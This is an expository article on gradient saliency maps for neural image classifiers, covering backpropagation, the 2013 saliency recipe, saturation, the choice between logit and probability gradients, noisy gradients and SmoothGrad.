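# Gradient saliency maps and the attribution methods built on them

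## What is a gradient saliency map and how is it computed?

A gradient saliency map is an image that shows how strongly one output of a neural network responds to each part of the input. For a photograph that a network labels "dog", the map has one value per pixel, and the value is large where a tiny change to the pixel would change the network's score for "dog" a lot. These values are derivatives, computed by backpropagation, which is also used to train the network.

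People want saliency maps because a classifier can be right for bad reasons. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a model that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map of the pixels behind a single answer might expose this reliance on snow, which may not show up in the model's accuracy.

An *attribution* is a set of numbers, one for each input feature, meant to measure how much that feature mattered to one prediction. A *saliency map* is an attribution in the form of an image. The simplest attribution for neural networks is the *plain gradient*, the unmodified derivative of the output score with respect to the input. It is also called the vanilla gradient, the sensitivity map or just saliency. It is old but still in use, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of 13 attribution methods,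 calls it the "foundational approach" of the gradient-based family.

An image has many thousands of features but the prediction is one score, so, as Wang and colleagues point out, there are infinitely many ways to divide the score among the features. The prediction alone does not determine which division is correct, so every method has to start from some idea of what it means for a feature to matter. The plain gradient uses local response, which is how much the score changes when a feature changes slightly.

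### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that turns a list of pixel values into a much shorter list of scores, one for each class, such as "dog" or "strawberry". A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms many weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and puts every result through a simple nonlinear function before the next layer receives it. A common choice for that function is the *ReLU*, max(0, *t*), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. Some such function has to be there. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without it a hundred layers could do no more than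 one. For a network with *m* layers, the whole computation is

$$S(x) = W^m \phi\big(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1}\big)+b^m,$$

where the $W$'s hold the weights, the $b$'s hold the biases and $\phi$ is the ReLU. Convolutional networks, the type of image classifier for which saliency maps became popular, fit the same formula. Their layers apply one small set of weights at every position in the image, which amounts to a weight matrix with many repeated entries.

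The scores that leave the last layer are *logits*, and they can be any real numbers. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}.$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of the training images. A saliency map is computed after training, with the weights fixed, and shows how a score changes when the pixels change.

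### The gradient and the backward pass

The derivative of a score with respect to one pixel value is the rate at which the score changes as that value changes and all the others stay fixed. The *gradient* is the list of these derivatives, one for each input value. A crude way to estimate it is to raise one pixel value slightly, run the network again, divide the change in the score by the size of the step, and repeat this for each pixel value. For the image above, this takes 150,528 extra runs, and rounding errors make the estimates unreliable.

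*Backpropagation* computes the whole gradient at once by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the input (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2015, *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*). The network first runs forward on the image while the computer stores the intermediate values. The computer then starts from the derivative of the score with respect to itself, which is 1, and works back one layer at a time, multiplying by each layer's derivative.

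Those layer derivatives are simple. For a weighted sum, they are just the weights. For a ReLU, the derivative is 1 if its input was positive on the forward run and 0 if it was negative, so each ReLU works as a gate that either lets the backward signal through unchanged or stops it. (At exactly zero the ReLU has a corner and no derivative, and the usual convention is to take 0.) For a network of ReLU layers the gradient of the logit for class $c$, written as a row, is therefore

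$$\nabla S_c = w_c\, D^{m-1} W^{m-1} \cdots D^2 W^2\, D^1 W^1,$$

where $w_c$ is the row of last-layer weights for class $c$ and each $D$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, the *mask* of that layer. The image enters this product only through the masks. Two quite different images that switch on exactly the same ReLUs have exactly the same gradient.

Many convolutional networks also contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The backward signal goes only to the position that held that value.

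Baydin and colleagues report that computing the gradient of a single score typically takes two to three times as much computation as evaluating the function, however many inputs there are. In their timing test, on a thermodynamic function of 50 variables, the backward method took 1.96 times as long as one evaluation of the function, while changing the variables one at a time took 28.6 times as long. The backward method needs more memory, because the computer has to keep the intermediate values from the forward run. The same backward pass that gives derivatives with respect to the weights during training can also give derivatives with respect to the input.

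### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two inputs, three ReLU units, no biases and one score:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$

$$S = h_1 - 2h_2 + h_3.$$

At the input $x = (2, 1)$ the forward run gives $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 1$ and $h_3 = 0$, so the score is $3 - 2 + 0 = 1$. For the backward pass, each unit sends back its weight in the score, times its mask, times its own input weights:

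| Unit | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Mask | Weight in S | Input weights | Part of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| h2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | (1, −1) | (−2, 2) |
| h3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The parts add up to a gradient of (−1, 3). Changing one input at a time confirms this. Raising $x_2$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the score from 1 to 1.3, which is three times the change in $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.9.

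The third unit contributes nothing to the gradient here because its mask is 0. It switches on only when $x_2$ is larger than $x_1$. At the input (1, 2), $h_3$ is on and $h_2$ is off. The gradient is (0, 2), so a small change in $x_1$ has no effect on the score. The weights are the same in both cases, but a gradient describes the network at one input and can be quite different at another.

### Explaining single decisions by local gradients

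The idea of treating such a gradient as an explanation is older than its use on deep image classifiers. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, started from a complaint about the methods of the time, most of which reported the features that matter across a whole data set. Someone with one case in hand wants to know why that case got its label. For a classifier with two classes, where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the positive class, they defined the *explanation vector* of a case $x_0$ as

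$$\eta(x_0) = \nabla p(x)\big|_{x=x_0}.$$

The sign of each entry indicates whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's magnitude indicates by how much.

Baehrens and colleagues used Gaussian processes, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers rather than deep networks. Some of these classifiers output a label with no smooth probability to differentiate, so the researchers fitted a second, smooth classifier to imitate the original's labels and differentiated that instead. For a support vector machine that told handwritten 2s from 8s, the original and the imitation disagreed on only 2% of the test images. When the researchers altered the digits step by step in the direction of the explanation vector, some of the 2s gained the missing strokes and turned into 8s. Others changed in the right places but did not become 8s.

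Their best evidence comes from chemistry. They trained a Gaussian process to predict whether a compound causes mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular substructures as the features, and computed the gradient for each of 4,512 test compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of these substructures cause mutations, and nine of the ten had positive gradients. Five others were known to counteract such effects, and all five had negative gradients, with an average rank of 138 out of 142. Nobody had given the model this knowledge. The gradients also revealed an exception that a single ranking for the whole data set would have hidden. Epoxide groups raised the predicted risk in most compounds, but in steroids their gradient was just below zero, which matches what chemists had known since the 1980s, that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids.

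I would not carry this success over to images too quickly.

Chemists had independently established what each chemical feature meant, so the gradients could be checked against those meanings, whereas a single pixel has no such meaning.

### The 2013 argument and recipe

Baehrens and colleagues published the journal version of their paper in 2010. Two years later, a deep convolutional network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly image recognition contest, and by 2013 most entries used such networks. Backpropagation can differentiate these networks directly, whereas a support vector machine first has to be approximated by another model. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented the gradient map in the form most people now know.

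Their argument begins with a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ on an image $I$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$. Here the size of each weight shows how important the corresponding pixel is for the class. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, make the same point: in a linear model the parameters already serve as attributions. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image $I_0$ its first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

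$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\bigg|_{I_0}.$$

The gradient $w$ plays the role of the weights. In the two-input network above, the approximation at (2, 1) is $-x_1 + 3x_2$, which is exact as long as the same ReLUs stay on.

Simonyan and colleagues also interpret the largest derivatives as marking the pixels that need the least change to affect the score the most. They write that one can expect these pixels to lie on the object. This is a conjecture about trained networks that needs evidence, because it does not follow from the calculus.

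The recipe itself is short:

1. Run the image through the network and pick a class, usually the one with the highest score.
2. Propagate the logit of that class back to the pixels in a single backward pass.
3. Take the absolute value of every derivative.
4. For each pixel, keep the largest of the values for its three colour channels.
5. Do this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the image, and average the ten maps.

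The choice of the logit in step 2 departs from Baehrens and colleagues, who differentiated a probability. By the chain rule, the gradient of a softmax probability is

$$\nabla P_c = P_c\Big(\nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k\Big),$$

which mixes in the gradients of all the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues ran into this with another technique from the same paper, which builds a picture of a class by changing an image until its score is high. A probability can rise simply because the scores of other classes fall, and the pictures they got by maximising probabilities were poor.

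Step 3 discards the sign of the gradient. For the two-input network it leaves the values 1 and 3, which don't show that increasing $x_1$ lowers the score. Because of step 5, the maps in the 2013 paper are averages, and a map from a single backward pass may well look rougher.

Later papers still use the gradient but differ in how they turn it into a map. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still takes the maximum over the colour channels, while *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) adds up the magnitudes from the three channels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list both signed and unsigned versions under the name "saliency". So two papers that report results for "the gradient" may have computed slightly different quantities.

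### Finding objects without boxes

To test whether the maps find objects, Simonyan and colleagues entered the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' report, describes how each entry makes five guesses per image, each a class and a box. The image counts as correct if at least one guess names the right class and the overlap between its box and the true box of an object of that class is more than half the area the two boxes cover together. The top-5 error is the share of images with no correct guess.

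The Oxford network had learned from 1.2 million images with class labels but no bounding boxes. To draw a box from a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object's colours, and the 30% with the lowest as a sample of the background's. The standard segmentation algorithm GraphCut then separated object from background by colour, and the box went around the largest connected piece of foreground. They included the colour step because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head. They repeated the procedure for each of the network's top five classes.

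The error was 46.4%. The winner, New York University's OverFeat, was trained on the boxes and had an error of 29.9%. The Oxford group's entry from the year before, which used an older, fully supervised method, had an error of 50.0% on the same data. Wrong labels probably account for less than half of the 46.4%, since the network's top-5 error on classification alone was 17.7% on the validation images.

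This is a respectable result for a network trained without bounding boxes, and it supports the conjecture that large derivatives tend to fall on the object. It is hard to say how much the maps contributed, because GraphCut also contributed. The test also measures whether a map finds the object, which is different from explaining the prediction. If a network relied on the snow behind the husky, a map that correctly highlighted the snow would fail.

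### Four ways to change the gradient

Most later methods use a backward pass and change the gradient in one of four ways. Some average it, as SmoothGrad does over many noisy copies of the image. Baehrens and colleagues had already suggested averaging over a small neighbourhood to reduce the effect of outliers. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. Other methods multiply the gradient by activations, using the input values in gradient × input and the values of a hidden layer in Grad-CAM. The rest change how the signal travels backwards, mainly at the ReLU. They include guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network with which Simonyan and colleagues compared their method.

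## What does a gradient value say about a prediction?

A gradient value measures *sensitivity*, which is how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. People who look at a saliency map usually want to know each feature's *contribution*, which is how much of the score to assign to it. The two are easy to confuse. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction, and then as one the network is "looking at". The first description is right, but the second does not follow from it.

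Sensitivity and contribution differ even in a linear model. If the score is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, the sensitivity to feature $i$ is $w_i$, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that its contribution is more naturally $w_i x_i$. A feature with a weight of 5 and a value of 0 has a sensitivity of 5 but contributes nothing. The two also have different units. If someone stores pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, and rescales the weights to keep the scores the same, every sensitivity becomes 255 times as large but the contributions don't change.

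### Flat scores and zero gradients

Sensitivity and contribution come apart completely in a one-input network from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

Suppose a model's score depends on a single input $x$. The score rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for all larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0 because a small change in either direction leaves the score at 1, even though the input raised the score from 0 to 1. This is called *saturation*, where a feature has raised the score but small changes to the feature no longer affect it.

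Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement. If an input differs in only one feature from a reference input that stands for "feature absent" (here $x = 0$), and the two inputs get different scores, then that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement, but their method, integrated gradients, meets it.

Removing features one at a time can fail in the same way as the gradient. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a network with two inputs that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. At $(1, 1)$ the score is 1 and both derivatives are 0. Setting either input to 0 leaves the score at 1, and only setting both to 0 lowers it. The paper also shows the opposite problem with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. As $x$ passes 10, the gradient, and so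 the attribution, jumps from 0 to 1, although the score barely changes and is still only 0.01 at $x = 10.01$.

Saturation occurs in real networks as well as in these toy ones. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) tested for it in GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 22 layers. They multiplied the pixel values of thirty random ImageNet images by a factor that rose from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The score of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most of them it did so at a factor of about 0.2. The softmax can contribute to this by squeezing large differences between logits into probabilities close to 1, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because the logits and the activations of the hidden layers levelled off too.

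One of their images shows a reflex camera, which the network recognised with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out these areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the areas were hardly the reason for the answer. I don't think this makes the gradients wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and blacking out an area is a large one. But it is a mistake to read the map as showing which pixels were necessary for the answer.

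By definition, the gradient is exact for tiny changes, including changes to many pixels at once. If the image changes by a small $\delta$, the logit changes by $\nabla S_c \cdot \delta$. The gradient can therefore be used to find the faint disturbance that would change a score most. It can't show what the network would answer without the camera's lens, or how much of the score the lens accounts for, because those questions need a large change or a reference input, and a derivative at one point involves neither. It is even less suited to causal questions about the world outside the model. Sarpong and Commey note that gradient attributions become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and papers rarely state them.

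### Logits or probabilities

Even for tiny changes, one has to choose which output to differentiate. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the logit of the predicted class, as Simonyan and colleagues did in 2013. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) reports that most methods do the same but that the choice is still debated.

The gradient of a probability, given in the previous section, follows from two derivatives of the softmax:

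$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_c} = P_c(1 - P_c), \qquad \frac{\partial P_c}{\partial S_k} = -P_c P_k \quad (k \neq c).$$

Raising a class's own logit raises its probability, and raising a rival's logit lowers it. The chain rule multiplies each of these by the gradient of the corresponding logit and adds them up. Since $1 - P_c$ is the sum of the rivals' probabilities, the result can be written as

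$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k).$$

A probability gradient is a weighted sum of comparisons between the class and each of the other classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves that the same formula holds for Grad-CAM heatmaps.

The choice between logit and probability can reverse the ranking of two pixels. In the earlier example, the three classes have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose the derivatives of the three logits are (3, 3, 0) for one pixel and (1, −1, 0) for another. The derivative of the first class's logit is three times as large for the first pixel as for the second. But the derivatives of that class's probability are about 0.18 and 0.39, so the second pixel ranks higher. This is because the first pixel raises the second class's logit as much as the first's. Lerma and Lucas (2023) describe the extreme case in *Pre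 or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* If a feature raises all logits at the same rate, its logit gradient can be arbitrarily large while its probability gradient is exactly zero.

Probability gradients shrink as the network becomes confident. The weights in the formula add up to $P_c(1 - P_c)$, which is about 0.006 for the camera image. This does little harm within a single map, because a common factor dims all pixels equally, but it matters when someone compares gradient sizes between images or adds gradients from several of them. Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities in general, but logits for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

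### Signs, colour channels and outliers

After the backward pass, each pixel of a colour image has three signed derivatives, and a map needs one brightness.

Whether to keep a gradient's sign depends on the images. Smilkov and colleagues note that handwritten digits in the standard MNIST data set are always white, so a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class. On ImageNet they got clearer pictures from absolute values. They suggest this is because the sign there depends on the surroundings, so that a ball gets negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, trained classifiers to switch their answer whenever an image contained a planted pattern, so that they knew which pixels mattered.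 Signed and absolute versions of the same attributions highlighted clearly different regions.

The next decision is how to combine the colour channels. Suppose the derivatives for red, green and blue are (4, −4, 0) at pixel A and (3, 3, 3) at pixel B.

| Rule | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute value | 4 | 3 |
| Sum of absolute values | 8 | 9 |
| Signed sum | 0 | 9 |

Simonyan and colleagues used the first rule, and Sundararajan and colleagues used the second in their 2016 paper. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying from several types of data when some are missing, also sums absolute values so that channels cannot cancel. The zero in the last row is correct, but the signed sum measures only the effect of raising all three channels together. The score does not respond to that change at pixel A, though it does respond to a shift between red and green.

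A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the brightness scale runs up to the largest value, the map can be almost entirely black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this makes the top 500 or so pixels equally bright, and the map no longer shows differences among them.

### Adding the same function to every logit

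The case of a feature that raises all logits equally leads to a broader objection, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, worked out. Take any function $g(x)$ of the image and add it to every logit. In the softmax, the factor $e^{g(x)}$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels:

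$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^g e^{S_c}}{e^g \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities, and therefore the predictions, unchanged for every image. But it changes the gradient of each logit from $\nabla S_c$ to $\nabla S_c + \nabla g$, and since $g$ is arbitrary, the saliency map can be too.

The small network from the previous section gives a numerical example of this. At the input (2, 1), its score was 1 and its gradient was (−1, 3). Let the network's score be the logit for "dog", let the logit for "cat" be 0 for all inputs, and add $g(x) = 10x_1$ to both logits.

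| Quantity at (2, 1) | Original network | With $10x_1$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for dog | 1 | 21 |
| Logit for cat | 0 | 20 |
| Probability of dog | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the dog logit | (−1, 3) | (9, 3) |
| Gradient of the log-probability of dog | (−0.27, 0.81) | (−0.27, 0.81) |
| Gradient of dog logit minus cat logit | (−1, 3) | (−1, 3) |

Judged by the gradient of the dog logit, $x_2$ is the more important input in the original network and $x_1$ is the more important in the altered one, where its gradient has the opposite sign. Choosing $g = -S_{\text{dog}}$ makes the dog logit 0 for every image and its saliency map blank, but the network still recognises dogs as well as before.

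Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own. This is a little too strong, since the gradient still correctly describes the logit that a particular network computes. But people want to explain predictions, and the same predictions are compatible with any logit gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs get equal attributions. Gradients meet this requirement when one explains a probability by differentiating it, but not when one differentiates a logit instead. Ordinary training does not determine the logit gradient either, because the usual loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

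Lerma and Lucas (2023) did this to a real network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They took VGG19, a convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, summed the activations in the top left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The probabilities did not change. They then computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for images of a soccer ball, a maze drawn on grass and a dog. The original network's heatmaps fell on the relevant parts of each image. With the altered network, the heatmaps computed from logits moved to the top left corner in all three cases, while those computed from probabilities did not move.

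The alteration needs no retraining or change to the images, and further training would not remove it because the loss does not depend on the added term. Someone could therefore upload the altered network to a public repository, and tests of its predictions would not reveal the change. Lerma and Lucas also suggest that ordinary training might produce a similar effect by accident, but their demonstration does not show this because it consists of a few images and a change designed to cause the damage.

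### What log-probabilities and logit differences leave unsolved

The table above already contains a remedy. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla \log P_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k.$$

Adding $g$ to all logits adds $\nabla g$ to the first term and, because the probabilities sum to 1, subtracts it in the second. It also cancels in the difference between two logits. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a similar correction in 2017, which subtracts the average contribution over all classes from the contribution to each class.

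The gradient of a log-probability again shrinks toward zero as the network becomes certain of class $c$, because it equals the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\big(P_c/(1 - P_c)\big)$, times $1 - P_c$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing the output of language models to their training data, compares the two measures. *GAUGE* avoids the shrinking gradient by using the plain logit, but the plain logit changes when the same amount is added to every logit. Log-odds avoid both problems, since a shift common to all logits cancels in them, as it does in log-probabilities.

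The gradient of a logit difference does not shrink toward zero when the softmax saturates, but computing it requires choosing a second class to compare against. The pixels that distinguish a husky from a wolf may differ from those that distinguish it from a teapot, and a model with 1,000 classes has 999 such maps for each prediction.

None of these outputs prevents saturation. If all the logits are flat around an image, so are their differences. These outputs don't make the gradient stable either. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that one can add a ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct class. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative with respect to a pixel can change by 10. Two networks can therefore give almost the same probabilities and still have very different gradients.

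### Are the logits a hidden model of the images?

If logit gradients can be anything, it is odd that those of ordinary networks tend to fall on the object at all. Srinivas and Fleuret offer an explanation, which starts by treating the logits as a probability model of the images themselves. Define a joint density of images and classes,

$$p(x, y = i) = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the total 1. Working out the probability of each class for a given image by Bayes' rule gives back exactly the softmax. If all classes are equally common, the density of images within class $i$ is proportional to $e^{S_i(x)}$, and since $Z$ does not depend on the image,

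$$\nabla_x \log p(x \mid y = i) = \nabla_x S_i(x).$$

In this view, the gradient of the "dog" logit points in the direction that makes the image a more typical picture of a dog. Adding $g$ to all logits changes which images are common but does not change the odds between classes for any image.

They hypothesise that gradient maps look structured because this *implicit density* resembles the real distribution of images in each class, although nobody trained the network for that. To test this, they moved the density closer to the data or further from it and examined how the maps changed. They used 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes.

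To improve the density they added a *score-matching* term to the training loss. "Score" here is the statistical name for the gradient of a log density, and the aim is to match the model's gradient to that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but integration by parts turns the mismatch into an average over real images that involves only the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla_x^2 \log p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla_x \log p(x) \rVert^2\Big] + \text{constant}.$$

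Making this small puts real images near local peaks in the density, where the slope is gentle and the surface curves downwards. The researchers estimated the curvature from the average change in the logit when they added a little random noise to the image. They replaced the ReLU with a smooth version because the method needs second derivatives. They trained a second network with the opposite objective, which pushed the curvature up to a fixed limit, and a third with only a penalty on large gradients.

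| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The last column checks the densities. The researchers started from random inputs, followed the logit gradient uphill to generate images of a class, and counted how often a separately trained classifier recognised them.

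The researchers tested the maps by setting the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average pixel value and measuring how much accuracy remained. If a map is good, removing its lowest-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy only slightly. The networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty did best, and the one trained with anti-score-matching did worst. Because some networks may tolerate missing pixels better than others, the researchers also used each of the four networks' gradients to choose which pixels to remove, then tested the ordinary network on the resulting images. The pattern was the same, and it matched how clear the maps looked.

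Better implicit densities therefore seem to go with better maps. The 5.8-point drop in accuracy from score matching depends on the settings. With other settings, a network reached 75.37% accuracy, and the classifier recognised 85.64% of that network's generated images. But the gradient penalty did about as well without explicitly modelling the data, so smoother logits may explain much of the improvement.

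The experiment is less convincing about ordinary networks, which the hypothesis was meant to explain. The ordinary network assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, which a good model of photographs would not do. In the last test, the score-matched network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at showing which parts of an image the ordinary network could do without. A map can apparently do well on this test by showing where the object is, whichever network it came from.

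A later comparison supports the same conclusion. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) compared classifier gradients with those of diffusion models, image generators that directly estimate the gradient of the data's log density. The two sets of gradients looked similar for classifiers trained to withstand small changes to the image, but not for ordinary classifiers.

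Ordinary gradients can reflect information about the data set that has little to do with the image being explained. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) used images made of two blocks, with the informative block at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. When the informative block was at the bottom, the gradients of standard networks also highlighted the uninformative top block, because the informative block was there in other images.

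## Why do plain gradient maps look noisy, and what does averaging change?

The plain gradient map of a photograph usually looks like a scatter of bright dots, denser on the object than elsewhere. Smilkov and colleagues give two possible explanations. The dots may be accurate, because the network's decision may depend on pixels spread across the image. Or the derivative may fluctuate so fast from one image to the next that its value at any single image means little. Removing the dots improves the map in the second case but hides part of what the network does in the first. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the question as unsettled.

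### Derivatives that jump between identical-looking images

Smilkov and colleagues support the second explanation with a small experiment. They added noise too faint for a person to notice, then recorded the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along a straight line from the original image to the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed a great deal, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image.

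In a ReLU network, the gradient stays constant until some unit switches on or off, and then it can jump. Ordinary training fits the scores to the labels but doesn't keep these jumps small.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) studied how the jumps add up with depth. The experiment used randomly weighted networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, where knowing one value doesn't help predict the next.

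Counting paths through a ReLU network shows why the gradients for two inputs can be almost uncorrelated. The gradient is a sum over paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every ReLU on it is active. Suppose half of the units in each layer are active for one input, half are active for another, and a quarter are active for both. Then half of the first input's active units in each layer are also active for the second. After $L$ layers, the two inputs share only $1/2^L$ of their active paths, which is also the correlation between their gradients. For 10 layers, it is about 0.001.

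Residual networks, or resnets, add each block's input to its output, which slows the decay. With batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 for a resnet with 100 layers, or 0.7 if each block's contribution is scaled to a tenth.

The theorem on shattered gradients makes rapid gradient fluctuation plausible in deep ReLU networks, but it doesn't quite show that shattering causes noisy saliency maps. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) and other later papers nevertheless cite it as the cause. The theorem applies to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. It also assumes that the two inputs share no more active units than expected by chance, whereas two nearly identical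 photographs share many more. The evidence for rapid fluctuation in a trained classifier comes from a small experiment by Smilkov and colleagues.

### Noise from pooling and strides

Max pooling is a simpler source of some of the noise. A max-pooling layer passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest value, so in a two-by-two block, the other three positions get zero. Average pooling would give each of the four positions a quarter of the gradient.

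Strided layers, which move their window more than one position at a time, also treat neighbouring positions unequally. For example, a window three positions wide that moves two positions at a time covers positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Positions 3 and 5 each receive signals from two windows, while position 4 receives a signal from only one.

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues measured these effects by spatial frequency, which is how quickly values alternate across an image. A broad glow has a low frequency, and a checkerboard of single pixels has the highest. In ResNet50, an image classifier, the high-frequency part of the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling layer. The same thing happened in an untrained copy, so training can't have been the cause. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the gradients contained much less high-frequency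 noise.

The gradient is still correct in these cases, because a tiny change at a position that didn't hold the maximum has no effect on the layer's output. But a pattern that also appears in an untrained network is weak evidence of what the network has learned, so part of the noise can accurately describe the network and still be useless as an explanation.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested whether the gradient's high frequencies carry information. They used the gradient to predict how the output would change when the image changed, then removed the high frequencies and predicted again. The errors were nearly the same, and smaller than with a shuffled gradient or one set to zero. They conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative, but this depends on which changes one makes to the image. If the change consists only of fine detail, a gradient without high frequencies predicts no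 effect at all, however much the network's output changes.

To reduce noise, FORGrad filters out the gradient's high frequencies, with a cut-off chosen separately for each network and attribution method. It does not need averaging. It improved maps from convolutional networks more than maps from vision transformers.

### How SmoothGrad works

Smilkov and colleagues proposed averaging instead. If the gradient fluctuates around a meaningful value, the mean over many similar images should be closer to that value than the gradient at any one of them. Their method, *SmoothGrad*, works as follows:

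1. Make $n$ copies of the image.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of every copy.
3. Compute the gradient of the same class score for each copy.
4. Average the $n$ gradients.

In symbols,

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

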